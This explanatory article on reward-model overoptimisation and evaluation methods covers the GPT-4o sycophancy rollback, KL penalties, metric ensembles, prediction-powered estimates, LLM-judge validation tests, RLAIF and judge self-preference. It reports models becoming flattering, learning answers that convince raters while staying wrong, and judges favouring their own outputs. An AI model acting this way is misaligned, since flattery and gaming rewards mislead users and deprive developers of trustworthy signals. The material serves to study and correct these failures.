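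The experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters and strict time limits. People with more time or expertise might have caught more mistakes. But most users probably spend less time than the limits allowed when checking a chatbot's answer.

These results extend what Gao and colleagues found. In their simulation, the learned score that stood in for human judgement kept rising while the simulated human's score fell. With real people, approval itself can rise while correctness stays the same, so asking the same kind of raters again doesn't reveal the problem.

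### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind it at the time. Users complained that the model had become too flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within about a week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

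Adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model could give a candid answer or a flattering one.

| Answer | Main reward | User-rating reward | Total with 20% weight on user ratings | Total with 50% weight on user ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Changing the weights of the two rewards reverses which answer training favours, even though the rewards themselves stay the same. User ratings can still be useful for other requests, where a thumbs-down usually means the model made a mistake.

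According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the problem. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of good results in A/B tests, in which a small share of users tried the new model. OpenAI says the measures in these tests included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company was therefore using the same kind of feedback to train the model and to decide whether it had improved, which is much like evaluating a translation system with the metric it was tuned on.

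OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This might help if users come to regret flattering advice, but it won't help with mistakes they never discover.

In its own account, OpenAI says only that each change may have played a part. The account supports the view that user ratings contributed to the flattery, but doesn't show how much of it they caused.

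### KL penalties and early stopping

Liu and colleagues explain that developers commonly use a KL penalty to stop the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. In the example with summary E, a β of 0.1 would keep E below 0.1% of the output. This works here because E was rare to begin with, so the penalty for making it common would be large.

The experimental evidence is less encouraging. Gao and colleagues trained policies with different penalties and found that, at the same KL divergence, a policy trained with a penalty had a higher score from the small reward model but no higher gold score. The penalty seemed only to make the policy stop sooner. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

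This suggests that a developer could get much the same benefit as a penalty provides by ending training earlier. That is consistent with OpenAI's finding that people gave poor ratings to a version of InstructGPT trained without a penalty, because a policy trained without one for the same number of steps can move further from its starting point, possibly past the point where quality peaks.

KL divergence is also a crude measure of risk. Changes in wording can raise it a lot without affecting quality, while a small change that alters the policy's behaviour considerably can hardly raise it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, though it eventually reached a higher gold score. A limit that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another.

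To stop early, the developer has to know when quality has peaked, but the learned reward keeps rising after that point. One option is to have people compare versions saved at different points in training. Another is to fit the formula for reinforcement learning to the early part of a run and predict the peak, but small errors in the coefficients can change the prediction a lot. Raising a/b from 3 to 3.3 moves the predicted peak from a KL divergence of about 55 to about 99. The developer would also need human scores to fit the formula, since the gold reward model exists only in the simulation.

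Stopping training early can't remove an error that affects the model from the start. If raters slightly prefer flattery, even a short training run will make the model a little more flattering.

### Combining several scores

An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models or metrics, which can cancel errors they don't share. In the four-summary example, suppose a second metric gives A 0.85 and B 0.70. The averages are then 0.825 for A and 0.775 for B, so the ensemble ranks them correctly. Averaging doesn't help if the second metric also overrates B, perhaps because it learned from the same ratings.

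Translation provides some evidence for ensembles. Pombal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kovacs and colleagues in which choices of translation made with several metrics agreed better with human judgement than choices made with one.

The early automatic ranking for WMT25 shows the limits of averaging several metrics. For most languages, the organisers averaged three trained metrics and two LLM judges. They acknowledge in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that trained metrics' scores often correlate strongly with each other. They added the LLM judges partly to counter this, but some competitors had used the same kind of judge, GEMBA, as their reward model.

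The ranking from such an ensemble can depend heavily on its mix of trained metrics and LLM judges. For English–Egyptian Arabic, all three trained metrics gave a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT a better score than Gemini 2.5 Pro, while both LLM judges scored Gemini higher. The combined ranking put Shy-hunyuan-MT first and Gemini eighth. These scores alone can't show which group was right, since trained metrics may favour systems tuned on similar metrics and LLM judges may favour the style of language models.

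Gao and colleagues suspect that reward models correlate substantially, so reward models for chat assistants probably share errors. If they all learned from people who accept confident but wrong answers, adding more models won't correct the mistake.

### Collecting fresh preferences

Developers can collect preferences again as the policy changes, so that the reward model also learns from the new kinds of response. OpenAI did this to some extent for InstructGPT. In the example, once the policy began to write summary E, people would score it low.

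Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

k × (d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k)) = d × (a − b × log d) + b × d × log k

The last term is the gain from collecting fresh data. A single run's gold score is b × d at its peak, so covering the same distance in four stages would multiply that score by 1 + log 4, or about 2.4. The formula can't hold for every k, because it predicts unlimited gains as k grows. Gao and colleagues didn't test it experimentally, so it is better evidence that fresh data should help than of how large the gain would be.

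New judgements correct a reward model only where people notice what is wrong. Fresh ratings would probably have removed summary E, because people recognise it as bad. They wouldn't have removed the programs that passed people's own tests in Wen and colleagues' study, and might have taught the next reward model to prefer them. Giving raters more time, or a way to check the facts, would address the errors they miss more directly than collecting more quick judgements.

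### A final evaluation that played no part in training

Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training. Pombal and colleagues found that switching to a different metric may not help by itself. They measured how well each metric agreed with people on all the 2024 comparisons involving Tower-v2, which had used COMET to choose its translations. The figures are soft pairwise accuracy averaged over 11 language pairs.

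| Metric | Against all other systems | Against the strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| Corrected COMET | 0.828 | 0.685 |

MetricX and xCOMET did no better than COMET at judging translations that COMET had chosen, most likely because they resemble COMET too closely. chrF works very differently, but it did much worse. An independent metric is only useful if it also measures quality well on the texts being judged, and how well chrF does this seems to vary considerably between competitions.

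The last row shows Pombal and colleagues' remedy, MintAdjust. A program learns to predict COMET's scores from several other metrics, using translations that weren't selected with COMET. It then predicts what COMET's scores for Tower-v2 would have been without the interference. The gain over plain COMET is tiny in the first column and small in the second. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.866 in the first column, but it was the best of many versions tested on the same data, so this may be too optimistic. The method requires developers to know which metric influenced the system, and competitors don't always disclose this.

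Human evaluation avoids the dependence on metrics, but it works best when the evaluators can notice what the training raters missed. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, people who had 3 minutes accepted most of the trained models' wrong answers, while the correct answers had come from groups of three to five people with no time limit. A developer who trained on quick ratings would learn little from more quick ratings, and would need a smaller number of slower, better-informed judgements.

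## Combining few human judgements with many automatic ones

A developer who can afford only a few careful human judgements can still have an LLM judge score thousands of outputs. *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats collaboration between people and language models as a separate category of evaluation method. In the simplest version, people score a small sample of the outputs, and the developer uses their scores to correct the judge's average score.

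### The prediction-powered estimate

Suppose a developer wants to know what average score people would give a chatbot's answers. An LLM judge scores 1,000 answers, and its average is 80. For another 50 answers, chosen at random, the developer collects scores from both the judge and people. The judge's average on these is 82 and people's is 76, so the judge is 6 points too generous. The developer applies this correction to the large sample:

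80 + (76 − 82) = 74

This prediction-powered estimate uses a statistical method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It is lower than people's average of 76 because the judge scored the 50 answers 2 points higher than the other 1,000, which suggests that those 50 were slightly better than usual.

The advantage is precision. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 for human scores, 18 for the judge's scores, and 10 for the gap between them on the same answer. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically lies from the true value, is then

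√(18²/1,000 + 10²/50) ≈ 1.52

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only, 50 answers | 76 | 2.83 | 70.5 to 81.5 |
| Judge only, 1,000 answers | 80 | 0.57 | 78.9 to 81.1 |
| Both combined | 74 | 1.52 | 71.0 to 77.0 |

With human judgements alone, the developer would need about 172 labelled answers to get a standard error of 1.52. The automatic judge alone seems to give the most precise estimate, but its interval reflects only chance variation, not the judge's tendency to rate answers too highly.

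The method works well here because the gap varies much less than the human scores do. These standard deviations imply a correlation of 0.87 between the judge and people. If the correlation were only 0.3, the gap would have a standard deviation of about 22.5, and the combined standard error would be 3.24, worse than using people alone. Statisticians avoid this by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = 76 + λ × (80 − 82)

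A weight of 1 gives the estimate above, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's scores follow people's. For the weak judge it is about 0.32, which lowers the standard error to 2.70, slightly less than with human judgements alone.

The 50 labelled answers must be a random sample of the answers the developer cares about. Suppose the judge's scores are 6 points too high on hard questions and 2 points too high on easy ones, and half the questions are of each kind. A developer who had people label only answers to hard questions would subtract 6 points instead of 4. WMT asks people to score the texts on which systems differ most, which would cause this kind of problem unless the calculation accounted for how the texts were chosen.

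The correction also applies only to averages. Subtracting 6 from every score doesn't change which of two answers the judge prefers, so it can't repair a judge used for choosing responses or for training.

### How much annotation a metric can save

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply this method to comparisons between translation systems. For each source text, they take the difference between two systems' human scores and the difference between their metric scores. When there are far more unlabelled texts than labelled ones, the share of human annotation that a metric saves, at the same precision, is approximately

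saving ≈ r²

where r is the correlation between the two kinds of difference. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the annotation, and saving half requires a correlation of about 0.71. They average this share over all pairs of systems and call the result the prediction-powered saving ratio.

| WMT data | Best metric | Saving with the best metric | Saving with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX XL | 15.5% | 1.3% |
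| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX XXL | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% |

These savings are far smaller than in the invented example, partly because some of what metrics predict well is the difficulty of the source text. Predicting difficulty helps to estimate one system's average score, but its effect cancels out when comparing two systems that translate the same text. Averaged over metrics and pairs of systems, the correlation was 0.17 to 0.25 for differences, depending on the dataset, and 0.27 to 0.43 for the scores of single systems.

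Giving both systems the same texts is still better. Using different texts for each raised the variance of the combined estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

Disagreement among annotators also limits the saving. By the square-root rule from earlier, a metric that perfectly predicted the average annotator would correlate with a single annotator at √r, where r is now the correlation between two annotators. The saving is the square of the metric's correlation, so it can be at most r. If two annotators' score differences correlated at 0.23, even a perfect metric could save no more than 23%.

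A metric that ranks systems well doesn't necessarily save much annotation. On the Japanese–English data, the LLM judge GEMBA-MQM came third of 35 metrics in soft pairwise accuracy but 16th in savings, at 6.2%. The newest LLM judges may save more, since they agree better with people on single translations. However, the 2026 results report this agreement as pairwise difference Pearson, which doesn't convert directly into savings. CometKiwi reached 0.60 on that measure for English–Chinese, which would suggest a saving of 36%, about twice the actual figure. Large average gaps between good and bad systems can raise the measure because it pools all pairs of systems.

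To check the method, Gao, Sicilia and Shi repeatedly drew small labelled samples from data where they knew every human score. Intervals based only on the judge GEMBA contained the true difference about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. The combined intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals based on human scores alone.

Very small samples caused a different problem, because the developer has to estimate the judge's weight from the same few labels and the usual significance test doesn't fully account for this. In simulations with 20 labelled texts and two equally good systems, the test wrongly declared one system better in up to 12.3% of cases instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, like the one used in soft pairwise accuracy, kept this error rate close to 5%.

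### When a judge may replace an annotator

The prediction-powered estimate requires people to label some of every new set of outputs. Researchers often want an LLM judge to label a whole dataset in place of an annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether this is justified. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 texts.

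The test leaves out one annotator at a time and asks who is closer to the remaining annotators, the judge or the person left out. Suppose three people score a summary 90, 80 and 60, and the judge gives it 75. With the third person left out, the judge's typical distance from 90 and 80 is

√((15² + 5²)/2) ≈ 11.2

The third person's distance is 25.5, so the judge wins on this summary. It also wins against the other two people, because 75 is close to the average of the three scores.

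For each annotator, the researcher then calculates the share of texts on which the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats an annotator if its share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance ε. Calderon and colleagues include this allowance because human annotation costs more, and they set it to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. A judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators after a correction for multiple significance tests.

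Because of the allowance, a judge can pass even if it is somewhat worse than the experts. For example, if an expert does at least as well as the judge on 80% of texts and the judge does at least as well as the expert on 70%, the expert is better. But with an allowance of 0.2 and about 130 texts, the judge could still count as beating that expert, before the correction for several tests. A pass therefore means that the judge is good enough given its lower cost, and someone labelling medical texts might want a smaller allowance.

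Calderon and colleagues tested six language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, nearly all of the models passed when judging how climate articles frame their subject and when judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews. None passed when comparing chatbot answers from MT-Bench or when rating summaries from SummEval.

The MT-Bench result seems to conflict with the 85% agreement Zheng and colleagues found between GPT-4 and experts, but their figure left out ties. Here GPT-4o also had to predict ties, and it matched the majority of experts 68% of the time. On average, only about two experts had judged each comparison, so with one left out, GPT-4o often had to match a single person. This makes the test noisy and harder to pass.

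On SummEval, four worked examples in the prompt were enough for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro to beat at least half of the annotators on average. The examples probably taught them how the annotators used the scale. The SummEval results without examples also show a weakness in the measure. Mistral's ratings correlated only 0.12 with people's, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o, yet Mistral matched or beat a random annotator more often (62% of the time, compared with 48%). Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to an uneven spread of ratings. When most summaries get the top score, a judge can do well by giving it to nearly everything.

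This test needs the same annotators to label all the texts, which is rare in large datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by measuring how agreement changes when the judge replaces a human on a panel. A program repeatedly draws a random sample of texts and at least three human labels for each, then replaces one of these labels with the judge's. It compares Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. By default, the judge may raise disagreement by up to 10%. In the earlier example with an alpha of 0.69, disagreement is 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, so alpha may fall by about 0.03. The judge passes if alpha stays within this limit in at least about 95% of the draws.

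Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When told to reason step by step, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). Choosing the best of five prompts for each model raised this to 95 (47%), though some of those prompts may have done best by chance. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one task is weak evidence that the model will pass on another. About 100 texts were often enough for the test.

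Both tests use the other annotators as the standard, so neither can detect a mistake that the judge shares with them. A judge that accepts the convincing but wrong answers that people accepted in Wen and colleagues' study could pass easily. A judge could also pass while ignoring a minority's preferences, since the test in *AltRA-Test* compares it with a typical annotator. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group when the judge has to represent several groups.

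### Why consistency is not validity

Tencent did not use such a procedure when it compared its judge, TransRubric, with ten annotators. The gold standard came from the annotators' own scores, so each annotator was partly compared with themselves, which gave them an advantage over TransRubric. Leaving out one annotator at a time, as the alternative annotator test does, would have removed this advantage.

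The judge agreed with the gold standard on 59.9% of pairs, and the three annotators who beat it agreed on 60.1% to 61.3%. With 651 pairs, chance could easily produce differences this small, so the judge was about as good as the best annotators. *Hy-MT3* reports this result for a judge built on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5, whereas Tencent's WMT26 results came from TransRubric running on Gemini 3.6 Flash, so neither test fully validates the other version.

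The judge's small variation between runs, 3.3 points compared with 15.6 among the annotators, is useful because a developer can rerun the judge and get nearly the same result. To see how little it reveals about accuracy, split the judge's error into a part that changes between runs and a part that stays the same. Suppose the constant part has a standard deviation of 12 points across translations, perhaps because the judge overrates literal ones. The typical error is then

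- one run of the judge: √(12² + 3.3²) ≈ 12.4 points
- the average of ten runs: √(12² + 3.3²/10) ≈ 12.0 points
- the average of ten people with independent errors: 15.6/√10 ≈ 4.9 points

Repeating the judge's evaluation hardly helps, but the errors of ten people partly cancel unless they share a bias. The 12-point figure is invented, and to estimate the real one, Tencent would need accurate scores that didn't depend on the judge or these annotators.

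### Preferences from AI instead of people

Developers can also use a language model's judgements to train another model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model compares two responses in place of a human labeller, and the reward model learns from its choices. The rest of the process can stay the same as in RLHF.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* to make a chatbot less harmful. They wrote a list of principles in plain language. A model criticised and revised its own responses according to these principles, then learned from the revised versions. Next, it wrote pairs of responses, and a language model chose the response in each pair that better followed a given principle. Anthropic trained a preference model on these choices together with human comparisons of helpfulness, so AI feedback replaced only the human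 judgements of harmlessness.

Lee and colleagues at Google compared the two kinds of feedback directly in 2023, using summaries of Reddit posts. They asked the AI labeller about each pair twice, with the summaries in both orders, and averaged the probabilities. If it gives A a probability of 0.7 when A comes first and 0.5 when B does, the label is 0.6. The reward model then learns to predict 0.6 instead of treating A as the certain winner:

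L = −0.6 log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − 0.4 log σ(r(B) − r(A))

People preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback to those from a model trained only by imitation about 70% of the time. The result for the model trained on human feedback was nearly the same, and people had no clear preference when they compared the two feedback-trained models directly.

RLAIF still depends on people. They write the principles or labelling instructions and choose the prompts. The AI labeller has usually been trained on human preferences, so it may repeat the original raters' biases, such as a liking for long or confident answers. People also have to check the result, because otherwise a developer could measure only how well the new model's answers match the AI labeller's preferences.

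The more recent tests of LLM judges give reason for caution about replacing human labels in general. The models that Omar and colleagues tested failed on more than half of the combinations, even with the best prompt for each model. Many of these tasks didn't involve comparing chatbot responses, so the failure rate doesn't predict how often RLAIF would produce a bad model. But it suggests that a developer should have people label about 100 pairs before generating a million AI labels, because more AI labels wouldn't correct a consistent preference for the wrong kind of answer.

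### Judges that prefer their own outputs

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour its own outputs over other models' outputs more than people do. Zheng and colleagues saw signs of it in 2023. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and they considered their data too limited for a firm conclusion. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that language models could often recognise their own summaries, and that training them to recognise their writing better also strengthened their self-preference.

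Tencent's translation results show how difficult self-preference is to identify from automatic scores. TransRubric's scores there are averages from two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5. *Hy-MT3* also reports scores from GEMBA, using OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. These are the averages over four sets of benchmarks for four of the strongest models, all with reasoning switched on:

| Translation model | TransRubric | GEMBA |
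|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.1 | 82.7 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 92.1 | 82.8 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 92.1 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.8 | 83.3 |

DeepSeek's model has a clear lead when it is one of the judges and comes last of the four when it isn't. Self-preference would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. TransRubric checks for specific errors, such as omissions, and DeepSeek's model may make fewer of them. With reasoning switched off, the same model came behind Kimi-K3.1-Pro on both measures, so any self-preference wasn't enough to put it first. The GEMBA scores also lie within 0.6 points of each other, which makes their order uncertain.

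Human scores for a random sample of each model's translations would help to separate these explanations. Suppose a judge gives its own model an average of 84 and a competitor 80. On the sampled translations, people score the judge's own model 8 points lower than the judge does, and the competitor 3 points lower. The corrected averages are 76 and 77, so the judge's bias towards its own model had reversed the order. With only 50 human scores per model, a one-point lead could easily be due to chance, but the developer would at least know that the 4-point lead in the judge's scores was unreliable.
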